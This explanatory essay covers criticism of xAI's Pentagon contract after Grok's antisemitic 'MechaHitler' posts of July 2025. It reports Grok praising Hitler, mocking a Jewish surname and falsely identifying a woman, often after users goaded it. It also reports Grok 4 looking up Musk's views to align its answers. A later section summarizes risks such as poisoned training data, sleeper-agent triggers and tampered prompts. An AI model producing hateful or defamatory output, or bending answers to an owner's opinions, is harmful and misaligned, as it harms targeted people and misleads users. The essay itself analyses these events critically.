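# Criticism of xAI's Pentagon contract after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

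## The posts, xAI's explanation and the contract award

xAI is Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. It makes Grok, a family of large language models, and a chatbot of the same name that answers users in public on the social network X. (xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and has since taken another name.) On 8 July 2025 the Grok account on X posted a string of antisemitic replies, praised Adolf Hitler and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". On 14 July the US Department of Defense, which has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025, announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

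Critics of that contract have objected to the posts, to the way xAI tests and documents its models, and to the Department's choice of xAI as a supplier. An argument for one of these complaints does not necessarily support the others, though people often treat them as one. The posts' relevance to military use depends largely on what caused them. They are weak evidence about any product for the military if the cause was old code that served only the account on X. If the cause was the model, or how xAI checks changes before release, Grok could have the same weakness in government use.

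### 4 to 14 July 2025

On Friday 4 July Musk wrote on X that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He had been complaining about the chatbot for some weeks. In June it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The answer was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a version that would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge". He also asked users to send in statements that were politically incorrect but true, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*.

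Over the holiday weekend, some of Grok's replies blamed deaths in the Texas floods partly on cuts to weather services by Musk and President Trump, while others repeated an old stereotype about Jewish executives and Hollywood. At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added several lines to Grok's public system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation to change a model's answers without retraining it. The new lines included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the change to Monday, citing Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, but the Sunday time given here comes from The Verge's more exact timestamp.

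xAI later said that a second change, which was not public, went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The replies that made the news came on Tuesday, when Grok's account mocked a Jewish surname and named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. It also used the name "MechaHitler", a character from the Wolfenstein video games, and a later post on the account passed off the name as satire. Its insults to Polish and Turkish politicians drew responses from both countries' governments.

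xAI switched off the bot's replies at 3:13 pm Pacific time on Tuesday, a little over 16 hours after the update. The company deleted a number of the posts, and on the same day it withdrew the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt. On 9 July Musk told a user that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", meaning that people had been able to manipulate it. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned that day without saying whether the posts had anything to do with it. That night xAI launched Grok 4. The model behind the posts had been its predecessor, Grok 3, according to the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, who followed the episode on a weblog. xAI's apology came in the night of 11 to 12 July, and the contract announcement on Monday 14 July.

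### How the Grok account produces a reply

When someone types "@grok" in a post, xAI's software assembles one long input for the model. The system prompt comes first, followed by material from X: the post that tagged the bot, earlier posts in the thread, any picture, and sometimes search results. The base model, a network xAI trained on a very large body of text, generates a continuation of this input piece by piece. The software then posts the result from the @grok account.

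The model receives both the instructions and the thread as text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are "still just doing the statistical trick of predicting the next word". On this view, an instruction makes some continuations more likely than others but does not work as a rule that the model must follow.

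The best-documented exchange concerns "Cindy Steinberg," the name on an X account that PolitiFact describes as a troll's. A user showed Grok a screenshot of a woman and asked who she was. Grok replied that she was Cindy Steinberg, tagged the account, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the floods. The identification was almost certainly wrong. NPR found what looks like the video the screenshot came from on TikTok as early as 2021, four years before the floods, and the tagged account appeared to have no connection with the woman.

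The reply then added a comment on the surname that the question had not asked for: "Every damn time, as they say". Antisemites use this catchphrase to suggest that a Jew is behind whatever they dislike. The phrase could have come from the model's training text or from posts on X, and the published record does not show which.

Several users asked what the phrase meant. Grok's first reply was now part of the thread, so the model was continuing from its own antisemitic remark. One answer, quoted by CBS News, called the phrase "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme" and then talked about Jewish surnames in left-wing activism. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, wrote approvingly about the episode. In the comments under Torba's post, a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler.

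That last question was meant to provoke an offensive answer, and Grok gave one. The request to identify a woman in a screenshot was not obviously meant to provoke a remark about surnames, and this difference matters for xAI's explanation.

### xAI's explanation

xAI posted its apology for what it called "horrific behavior" on the Grok account, followed by a technical account of the failure. The fullest copy is on a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, and it matches the long passages in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

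The company traced the root cause to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and said it was independent of the underlying language model. "Upstream" here seems to mean the software that prepares the model's input. The update restored eleven lines of deprecated instructions (retired by developers but not yet removed) to that input. Several were harmless instructions to answer in the language of the post, leave out links, admit when guessing and make no promises of action. Others described Grok as a "maximally based" AI ("based" is internet slang for saying unfashionable things without caring who objects) that was extremely skeptical and did not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media.

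xAI then ran what engineers call ablations: they take out one part of a system at a time and see whether the fault goes away. The company concluded that three instructions had done the damage:

- to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in the answer;
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging, without repeating what the post already contained.

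According to xAI, these instructions led the model to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings already present in a thread, including hate speech, instead of answering responsibly or refusing. The company said the fault affected no other service running on a Grok model. It deleted the instructions, tested the fix by simulating the threads that had triggered the replies, and promised to publish the new system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub.

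Much of the record fits xAI's explanation. The worst replies came within a single day, Grok's replies got worse as threads went on, and users who wrote to it as extremists got extremist answers. Musk's remark that Grok was "too compliant" also fits.

### What the explanation leaves open

Nobody outside xAI could check its explanation. The company had begun publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an earlier incident, so that the public could see its instructions to the model. On 10 July Willison used those files to guess at the cause and picked out the two lines from 6 July about biased media and political incorrectness. Two days later xAI blamed different text, including a line about offending the politically correct that Willison found nowhere in the published history. Grok had therefore received instructions that were not in the prompt on GitHub. xAI's statement also does not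 mention the lines from 6 July, although the company had withdrawn one of them during the crisis. It is unclear whether those lines contributed to the posts.

The replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood also came before both the public change of 6 July and the update of 7 July, which makes them hard to attribute to either. Engadget reports that some of Tuesday's Nazi references came without any prompting from users, so echoing users' posts would not explain them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI called the episode an isolated incident, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier Hollywood replies.

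xAI did not say why anyone had written the retired instructions in the first place. There are clues. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions that a prompt update some two months earlier had already warned Grok against automatic deference to mainstream authority or media, which is close to the wording of one of the eleven lines. The retired text may well descend from that version. The New York Times later tested Grok under dated versions of its prompts, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarizes the results. Under the prompt of 6 July the answer on political violence had flipped, and the left now came out as the more violent side. By 11 July the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly on government and the economy, while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. So xAI was using short instructions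 as a quick and cheap way to steer Grok's politics, and it is a fair inference that the eleven lines had once served the same purpose.

xAI described two stages of testing. Staff first evaluate a new model alone, then connect it to the Grok account and test the whole system, including the system prompt, against the range of personas found on X. Those personas should include neo-Nazis. xAI did not say whether the 7 July update skipped these checks, perhaps because it changed neither the model nor the official prompt, or whether the checks missed the problem. It announced additional "pre-release processes", which suggests a gap in the old ones. Monitoring was also slow. The company noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July but let the bot run until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later.

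The hardest question is why this model answered as it did, since none of the eleven lines of instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or the Holocaust. xAI was right to clear the model in a narrow sense, because by its account only the instructions changed that night, so the model cannot explain why Tuesday was worse than Monday. But the instructions did not supply the content of the replies, so it must have come from somewhere else. Musk came close to conceding this on 12 July, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. He had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". His complaint is hard to reconcile with the company's statement of the same day.

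In a comment that Willison quoted, the programmer Ian Bicking argued more sharply that other companies' models do not turn to Nazism after a small change of prompt. If Grok did, he reasoned, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. He was judging from general experience, not from a controlled comparison. Hall, by contrast, regards the problem as chronic in chatbots that learn from unfiltered online text. Microsoft's Tay praised Hitler in 2016, within a day of its release. But the incidents Hall pointed to date from before November 2022, and NPR adds that OpenAI has more recently employed large numbers of people to remove toxic material from training data. I therefore think Bicking's argument is the more plausible of the two for a model released in 2025.

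On 15 July, the day after the contract announcement, Willison relayed a notice from xAI about a related fault in Grok 4. When users asked the model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and answered from that. xAI changed the prompt so that Grok would no longer rely on outside sources about its own identity. The deprecated code was gone by then and the model was a different one, but it still based its answers on whatever text it came across.

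xAI had also offered similar explanations before. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI put it down to an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In May Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including one about a cat drinking water, and it also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. Suppose that all of these explanations are true. Then xAI lost control of Grok's instructions three times in about five months, and the weakness was in how the company managed changes, whatever one thinks of the model.

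### The award

The contract came from the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data and AI across the armed forces. On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government can pay under a contract, not an amount it has spent or promised to spend. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence, for warfighting, intelligence and office work. The CDAO issued the awards under its own acquisition authority and presented this as proof that the Department could buy technology as fast as it develops. The announcement did not mention Grok's posts of the week before.

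The Department had announced OpenAI's award about a month earlier, on 16 June, with the same ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the Department was initially committing just under $2 million. xAI thus joined an existing program on terms the CDAO had already given a competitor.

On the same day, xAI introduced Grok for Government, a set of products for public agencies. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* quotes the company as saying that every federal department, agency or office could now buy its products. That arrangement was separate from the Department's contract and went through the General Services Administration, which handles government-wide purchasing. News reports tended to mention the two together, but neither depended on the other.

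The Department of Defense's official contract notice, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), does not name xAI. It lists Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a company called AIQ Phase LLC, with identical terms. Since the CDAO named four companies and OpenAI already had its agreement, AIQ Phase must be xAI's contracting entity. Ithildin, an unofficial website that tracks Musk's companies, also identifies it as xAI's. Each agreement is a "prototype other transaction agreement", a form Congress created so that the Department could pay for prototypes outside most of the ordinary procurement rules.

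The Department initially obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to each of the three companies, one percent of the ceiling. NBC News describes the $2 million as a floor, with any further money depending on how each partnership went. In the autumn of 2025, HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, an entry in a commercial copy of federal spending records, listed $2.0 million as both the total committed and the potential value of the AIQ Phase agreement. The $200 million figure appears there only in the text of the Department's notice. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* still put the total for OpenAI's agreement at about $2.0 million at the end of March 2026, nine months after that award.

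Sources differ on when the contract ends. The Department's notice gives July 2026 as the estimated completion date, while the spending record runs from 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027. Anthropic also described its parallel agreement as lasting two years. The spending record lists the xAI award as competed, under a program solicitation, but does not give the number of bidders.

Neither the notice nor the spending record gives a signature date, so it is unclear when the Department became bound by the contract. HigherGov's *AIQ Phase* shows that xAI first registered as a federal contractor on 1 July 2025, a week before the posts. xAI was evidently preparing to do business with the government by then, and the two sides did not improvise the award after 8 July. But the notice and the start date both came after the posts and xAI's apology. Unless the Department signed well before it published the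 notice, it had several days to reconsider.

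## The case against the award

Objections to the contract began within a day of the announcement and came mainly from Democrats in Congress. Chuck Schumer thought Grok's posts were reason enough to question the award, a group of House members worried about Musk's influence over Grok, and others objected to how the Pentagon tests and buys AI. Many of Grok's sharpest critics that July did not mention the contract.

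### A lower standard for national security

On 15 July Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, criticized the award in two paragraphs of a speech on several subjects (Congressional Record, 2025). He complained that Musk's company had won $200 million "just days after" Grok glorified Hitler, and that "the same AI model" would soon be used in the Pentagon. He called the contract offensive and dangerous, and wanted the Trump administration to explain how it had come about, what its terms were, and why national security was not "worth meeting a higher standard".

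Schumer cited the posts as evidence against the contract. He did not mention xAI's safety practices or the other three companies. His argument works only if Grok's behavior on X predicts its behavior in military use, which he assumed when he spoke of "the same AI model." That assumption is the weakest part of his argument, because Grok 3 wrote the posts under instructions that xAI has since retired, and in reply to strangers, some of them neo-Nazis. xAI had launched Grok 4 before the award, and an officer summarizing reports would give the model very different text to work from. Schumer would have had a stronger argument if he had pointed to xAI's repeated failures to control its own prompts, which make it a risky supplier whatever version it delivers.

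He also treated the contract's maximum value as its price, although the Department had committed about $2 million, and he did not name the standard that xAI had failed to meet. His demand for an explanation does not depend on any of this. The Department announced the award six days after the posts without mentioning them, and officials could easily have said what they had checked.

Some critics objected more to Musk than to Grok. One, quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, wanted the government to stop giving Musk money.

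### Musk's control over Grok

On 18 July, Laura Friedman of California and nine other Jewish Democrats in the House wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. They pointed out that Musk had announced an improved Grok on 4 July and that the posts followed within days. According to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*, they took this timing as a sign that Musk might also have direct influence over Grok for Government. The Department would then depend on a product "subject to the whims of an unaccountable CEO". This concern extends beyond more posts about Hitler to any change Musk might make to what officials read.

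Their questions to Hegseth fell into three groups:

- whether Musk can, on his own, change the answers of Grok for Government or gain access to classified material through it, and whether the Department has verified this independently;
- what safeguards prevent unauthorized changes to the product's behavior;
- whether the Department has audited Grok since 8 July, and whether it can confirm that the same failure will not occur in military use.

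These questions concern the contract, and they address a weakness exposed by xAI's own account, which left unclear who could change Grok's instructions and who checked the changes. The members did not use a further example from that week. Users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, including questions about Israel and the Palestinians. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI adjusted the prompt. Musk's views had therefore shaped answers without anyone intervening, and a rule about who may edit the prompt would not have prevented this.

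The members' argument is weakest where it relies on Musk keeping the ability to alter the government product, because they did not know whether he had it. The timing does not show that he was involved in the posts, which xAI traced to old code. A government version could also run separately, with a fixed prompt unaffected by edits made for X. The management of any AI company can change its model, so to single out xAI, the members needed to show that Musk was under fewer restraints than his competitors. The earlier incidents with Grok's prompt partly support that claim, but they concern the public chatbot.

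In the letter, the members also accused the Department of ignoring antisemitism in its own ranks, citing Hegseth's defense of his press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, whom critics had accused of antisemitism. The Jewish newspaper The Forward had already made a similar point in *Antisemitic memes fail to disqualify Elon Musk’s ‘MechaHitler’ bot* (2025). It recalled that in April the Naval Academy had removed books about the Holocaust, antisemitism and American Jews, apparently at Hegseth's wish, and had taken down a display honoring its Jewish female graduates.

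The charge, if fair, might explain why nobody at the Department hesitated over the posts. But neither the members nor The Forward had evidence that anyone at the CDAO considered the posts and decided they did not matter. The office had given OpenAI the same contract ceiling in June, so it may just as well have been following a schedule that nobody thought to interrupt.

### Testing before use

The military has a formal process, called test and evaluation, for checking that a system is safe and fit for its intended use before anyone relies on it. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that the Department could not have put the four companies' models through this process properly.

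Khlaaf started from the CDAO's statement that it wanted the models for "critical national security challenges". Systems for that kind of work have long needed an independent assessment to support the manufacturer's claims, which normally takes much longer than the Department had taken over these awards. The Department had also just halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Khlaaf read as a signal to adopt AI faster and check it less. She judged from published results that the commercial models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military systems.

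Khlaaf used Grok as an example. She said xAI's staff had updated the system prompt to nudge the model toward a particular view, and that any AI company, or even an adversary, could do the same to a model in military use. xAI's account was slightly different: it said an update had restored old instructions by mistake. The difference matters little to her argument, because a harmful change that nobody intends or catches is also a failure of control.

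She listed other dangers that are not specific to xAI. If the military trains a model further on sensitive data, an outsider may be able to recover some of that data by studying the model's answers. An attacker can plant material on the web that developers later collect for training. A model may also be what researchers call a "sleeper agent", with hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Even office work carries some risk in her view, because models generate false information, and small errors in routine documents can end up in intelligence and then affect decisions that kill civilians.

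All of this applies to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as much as to xAI. Khlaaf objected to all four contracts, and xAI's conduct was one piece of evidence among several, so citing her against xAI alone leaves out part of her argument. If she is right, cancelling xAI's award would have left most of the problem in place.

Khlaaf's argument is harder to make because the Department had bought prototypes. DefenseScoop notes that experimental projects and research contracts may not need test and evaluation, and the Department answered that it would assess risks as part of the prototyping. Testing a system for its intended use is hard before anyone has decided what that use is. Khlaaf replied that experiments also carry risk, particularly if they involve real military data. That is a good reason to run some checks before an experiment begins, but a weaker reason to complete the whole test and evaluation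 process before signing a contract.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was more moderate in the same article. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO. Shanahan supported letting officials experiment, but before anyone used a model for intelligence analysis or operational plans, he wanted real confidence in it, based on both the companies' test results and the government's own tests.

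He also criticized the CDAO for answering questions about testing with the phrase "risk management practices" instead of promising to test the models with the companies. And he wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because the government could examine the models much more closely with them. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights, and xAI did not reply. I find Shanahan's version more persuasive because, under it, the award itself is defensible and the criticism depends on what the Department did before anyone relied on Grok, which outsiders could not judge in July 2025.

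Khlaaf criticized the contracts again in 2026, after The Intercept reported on their text. Under the contracts, the companies would carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which meant predicting the dangers of their own future products for the Department. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and again asked for independent assessment. This later objection avoids the problem of prototypes because it concerns who judges the risks, at whatever stage.

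### How xAI was chosen

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, a member of the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on 10 September. Her office summarized the letter in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). Warren cited the antisemitic posts, Grok's factual errors and its apparent lack of the usual safety filters, but much of her argument was about how xAI came to win an award.

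Warren quoted a former Pentagon contracting official, unnamed in the release, who said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere" and that the Department had spent months considering xAI's competitors. Field adds in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* that Warren relied on reports that nobody had considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025. Warren also cited analysts who thought the company lacked the kind of record that usually leads to defense work.

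The date matters because of where Musk was at the time. He was then a special government employee, a temporary appointee, and largely led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. He left in May. If the reports are right, xAI became a candidate while its owner was working for the government. Warren said the circumstances raised questions about whether Musk had received "inappropriate or undue consideration". She asked Hegseth to explain by 24 September:

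1. whether officials had ever discussed the contract with Musk during his government service;
2. whether the contract had gone through a "DOGE review";
3. what work xAI was to do;
4. how the Department planned to bring Grok into its operations;
5. who would be accountable for any operational or security failures that Grok caused.

These come from her office's summary. The full letter contained dozens of questions, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*. Warren herself used the phrase "uniquely troubling", and her press secretary confirmed that she had written no such letter about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Her position differs from that of Khlaaf, whose complaint covers all four companies.

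Warren also saw no sign that the contract limited what Musk could do with information about national security or his competitors, and she feared that xAI might train its models on service members' personal data. MeriTalk reports a related concern that Musk's companies might already be benefiting from Department data he had seen while leading DOGE.

Warren's suspicion about the selection has some support. xAI registered as a federal contractor only two weeks before the announcement, which is consistent with its being added late. But the evidence shows only that Musk had an opportunity to influence the award, not that he raised it with anyone, and companies can join a program late for ordinary reasons. The federal spending record also lists the award as competed. Calendars, emails and competition files would show who proposed xAI and when, so this is probably the easiest of the critics' claims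 to settle for anyone with access to them.

Warren made her argument about competition before the posts. In May 2025, a week after Reuters reported that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok, she wrote to Hegseth about AI contracting in general. Taylor and Ulmer, in *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*, quote her warning that consolidation can bring higher prices, concentrated risk and less innovation. She repeated the warning almost word for word in her September letter. The concern was therefore not a reaction to "MechaHitler", and the posts do not strengthen it. It also fits this award badly, since the CDAO gave four rival companies the same ceiling and xAI was the fourth. Her better point was that the Department might struggle to switch suppliers later if xAI gained control of important data.

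Warren wrote to Hegseth again in March 2026, this time about Grok's access to classified systems, as her office announced in *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026).

### Critics who left the contract alone

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), the best-known Jewish organization to speak out, called the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic, plain and simple" on 8 July, while they were still spreading. Max Zahn of ABC News also quotes its advice that companies like xAI employ experts on extremist rhetoric and coded language to help build guardrails. The Jewish Council for Public Affairs warned that the posts could fuel hatred and violence offline. Both groups were criticizing the posts, and the ADL was to some extent also criticizing xAI's safety practices. Neither could have been responding to the contract, which the Department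 had not yet announced. There is no known statement by a Jewish organization against the contract itself, though one may exist.

Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk on 11 July, also before the announcement. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok* (2025), published by Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, gives the full text and the names of the twenty signatories, of whom one, Don Bacon of Nebraska, was a Republican. The members asked what xAI had changed and what Grok had been trained on. They also asked why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the fault lay in the model itself, since Grok produced Nazi ideology so readily once filters were removed. xAI did not really answer that question in its apology the next day.

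The members were less careful in citing Grok's statement that "Elon's recent tweaks" had loosened its filters, since a model has no special information about what its developers did. xAI replied to the letter, and Jewish Insider quotes the company as calling harmful biases "failures to be eradicated". Tom Suozzi, one of the Democrats who had led the effort, thanked xAI for a thorough response but warned that companies racing to build the most successful product must guard against bigoted output.

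A second bipartisan letter followed on 21 July, whose first signatories were Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican. Fourteen senators and two House members signed it (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than a hundred times in an hour. They inferred from this and the Holocaust denial in May that xAI's review before release had clear gaps. They asked which tests the company ran before an update, whether any covered antisemitism or violence against Jews, and what had become of the checks it had promised in May.

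By then the award was a week old. The signatories mentioned that xAI was putting Grok into X and Tesla but did not mention the Department. Perhaps the omission made the letter easier for Republicans to sign. Bacon, Lankford and Chris Smith, the other Republican on the July letters, criticized Grok, but none of them signed Friedman's letter or Warren's. Some senators linked their criticism of Grok to the Department only later, as in a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published in February 2026.

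Two researchers at rival companies criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 on 9 July without a system card, the report in which leading AI developers usually describe how they tested a new model, what its limits are and which dangers they found. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, also quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the release "reckless". Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with safety reporting too, but said they at least tested their models before release and recorded their findings.

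Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had skipped testing and said it had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. A missing system card does not prove that nobody ran tests, so Marks went too far in saying that xAI did nothing. The complaint about secrecy still holds. Publishing a system card is customary, and, as Nolan points out, xAI had also joined other companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 in promising to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments.

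A system card might not have prevented the July posts, which did not follow the release of a new model, but it would have been more useful to a buyer. Without one, an agency choosing between four suppliers had no public test results for xAI to compare with the others'.

In the remarks that Al-Sibai and Nolan quote, Barak and Marks criticize xAI's safety practices but do not mention the contract. Their employers held the same kind of award from the same office. Barak acknowledged working for a competitor and said the criticism was "not about competition". Anyone could check that the document was missing, so their interest in the matter does not weaken the complaint much. But criticizing the whole program would have meant criticizing their own companies' business.

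There was little organized opposition to the contract itself. The closest example was a letter of 28 August in which Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, and 31 other organizations asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from all federal work. The Pentagon award appears only in a footnote to the letter. The signatories included the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Distributed AI Research Institute, but none had a name identifying it as Jewish.

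The groups based their argument on President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires federal agencies to buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. They said Grok's record showed that it was neither. Most of the groups oppose many of Trump's policies (Axios, 2025), so their choice of argument was tactical, but an administration can fairly be held to its own rules. The groups also cited "reckless" and "completely irresponsible" as the verdict of "leading industry experts", without saying in the text that the experts worked for xAI's competitors. The letter's scope is also inconsistent, because the groups asked for a ban on Grok alone but wrote that the government should trust no large language model until Congress passes strong regulation, which would rule out OpenAI, Google and Anthropic too.

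## The case for including xAI

The award can be defended without excusing Grok's posts. The Department gave reasons for the program as a whole, xAI advertised its products, and at least one outside expert explained why the government would want every major developer on its list. The contract's terms also support the award, a point neither side discussed much.

### Working with every leading developer

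The CDAO calls its policy "commercial-first", meaning that it adapts models that companies already sell. It expected that through the awards, officials would gain more experience with the most advanced models and the companies would learn what national security work requires. Military commands and headquarters staff already had access to many commercial models through an Army platform. The office's interest also predates the Trump administration. The 315th Airlift Wing's *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots* covers trials that began in December 2024.

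Lucas Hansen, the cofounder of CivAI, told the news site Decrypt that the government wanted ties with all the labs that matter. This makes practical sense because the lead in AI changes hands every few months. In the week of the posts, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the new Grok 4 first among the models it had measured. With four suppliers, officials can compare four models on the same task, bargain over price, and switch if a company toughens its terms or withdraws. If anything, Senator Warren's warning about consolidation supports having a fourth supplier.

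In its announcement, xAI (2025) offered agencies Grok 4 along with search and other tools. Some customers could also get custom models for national security and scientific work, and engineers with security clearances would help install them. Models would "soon" be available in classified environments. xAI presented the offer as a patriotic contribution and did not mention the posts or how it tested its models. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces it will begin using Grok, X's AI* (2025) adds that X gives Grok a constant supply of new human writing while competitors are running short of training data, an advantage xAI left out.

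The critics' best reply is that wanting several suppliers does not determine which ones to choose. The list was already selective, since it did not include Meta, which also develops large models. AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025) does mention Meta's work with the defense company Anduril on headsets for soldiers. The CDAO also described frontier companies as pioneers in addressing AI's risks. That description was too favorable to xAI, which had released Grok 4 five days earlier without a system card.

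The other companies also had longer records of government work. Anthropic had introduced models for defense customers in June, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. Anthropic said its first federal deployments came more than a year before the award. xAI announced its government products on the same day as the contract.

xAI's inexperience in defense is a weaker objection than it looks. Congress created prototype agreements partly to attract companies that do not normally work for the military, so the Department would have defeated one of their purposes by requiring a long defense record. HigherGov lists significant "non-traditional" participation in both xAI's agreement and OpenAI's.

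Defenders can also point out that July 2025 was an unlikely time for the White House to favor Musk. He and Trump were feuding in public over the president's budget bill, and Trump had threatened to cancel Musk's companies' contracts. The feud makes it less likely that the contract was a reward from the White House, but it does not answer Warren's question about how xAI became a candidate, which reportedly happened in the spring, before the two men fell out.

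### A small commitment

The Department had committed only about $2 million to xAI, for prototypes. If Grok proved unreliable, officials could stop there with little money lost, and they would have learned something about a model that other agencies might buy. OpenAI's agreement shows how slowly funding can increase. By March 2026 the Department had extended that agreement by a year, and its potential value had risen by one dollar, according to HigherGov.

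This is a good answer to anyone who treats the ceiling as a payment, but it is less convincing to critics who worry about what the contract leads to. Federal law allows the Department to follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition, if it chose the developer competitively. The spending record lists xAI's award as competed, so a small agreement could lead to a much larger one.

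Spending is also a poor measure of how much an agency depends on a product. In September 2025 the General Services Administration announced that federal agencies could have Grok for $0.42 per organization, which it described as the lowest price and longest term it had obtained from an AI company (GSA, 2025). An agency could build much of its daily work around Grok and spend less than a dollar on the license.

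xAI gained something besides money too. It announced the Department's contract as a "milestone" in the same text that invited every other federal agency to buy its products. An award from the Pentagon tells other buyers that a demanding customer has looked at the company, whether or not anyone there has tested the model.

Calling the work a "prototype" is reassuring only while it stays experimental. DefenseScoop reported in September that the Department had not publicly acknowledged any awards under the four agreements, so outsiders could not tell what the first $2 million was buying. In January 2026, six months after the award, Hegseth announced that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) quotes his promise of leading models on "every unclassified and classified network". The award's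 defenders could then no longer justify it as a small experiment.

### A government version would differ from the X account

xAI traced the posts to instructions that served only the account on X. A version for officials would have its own system prompt, and its users would give it reports and spreadsheets to work on, not threads full of neo-Nazis. Officials would also have little reason to goad it. On a classified network with no connection to the internet, the model could not read X at all. If xAI's account of the cause is right, these changes remove both the instructions that did the damage and the text that Grok was imitating.

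Changing Grok's instructions makes antisemitic replies less likely, but the model can still produce them because it learned the antisemitism in training, not from the retired instructions. Hansen understood why the government wanted xAI but cautioned that a model that has behaved harmfully in one setting may misbehave in another.

Hansen also described Grok as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model and examine or run it. This was true of Grok-1, whose weights xAI published in March 2024. In July 2025 it was not true of Grok 3, which wrote the posts, or of Grok 4, which xAI was offering to the government. The Department could have tested an open-weight Grok on its own computers without xAI's help, but it needed the company's cooperation to test Grok 4. It is not publicly known whether xAI handed over the weights.

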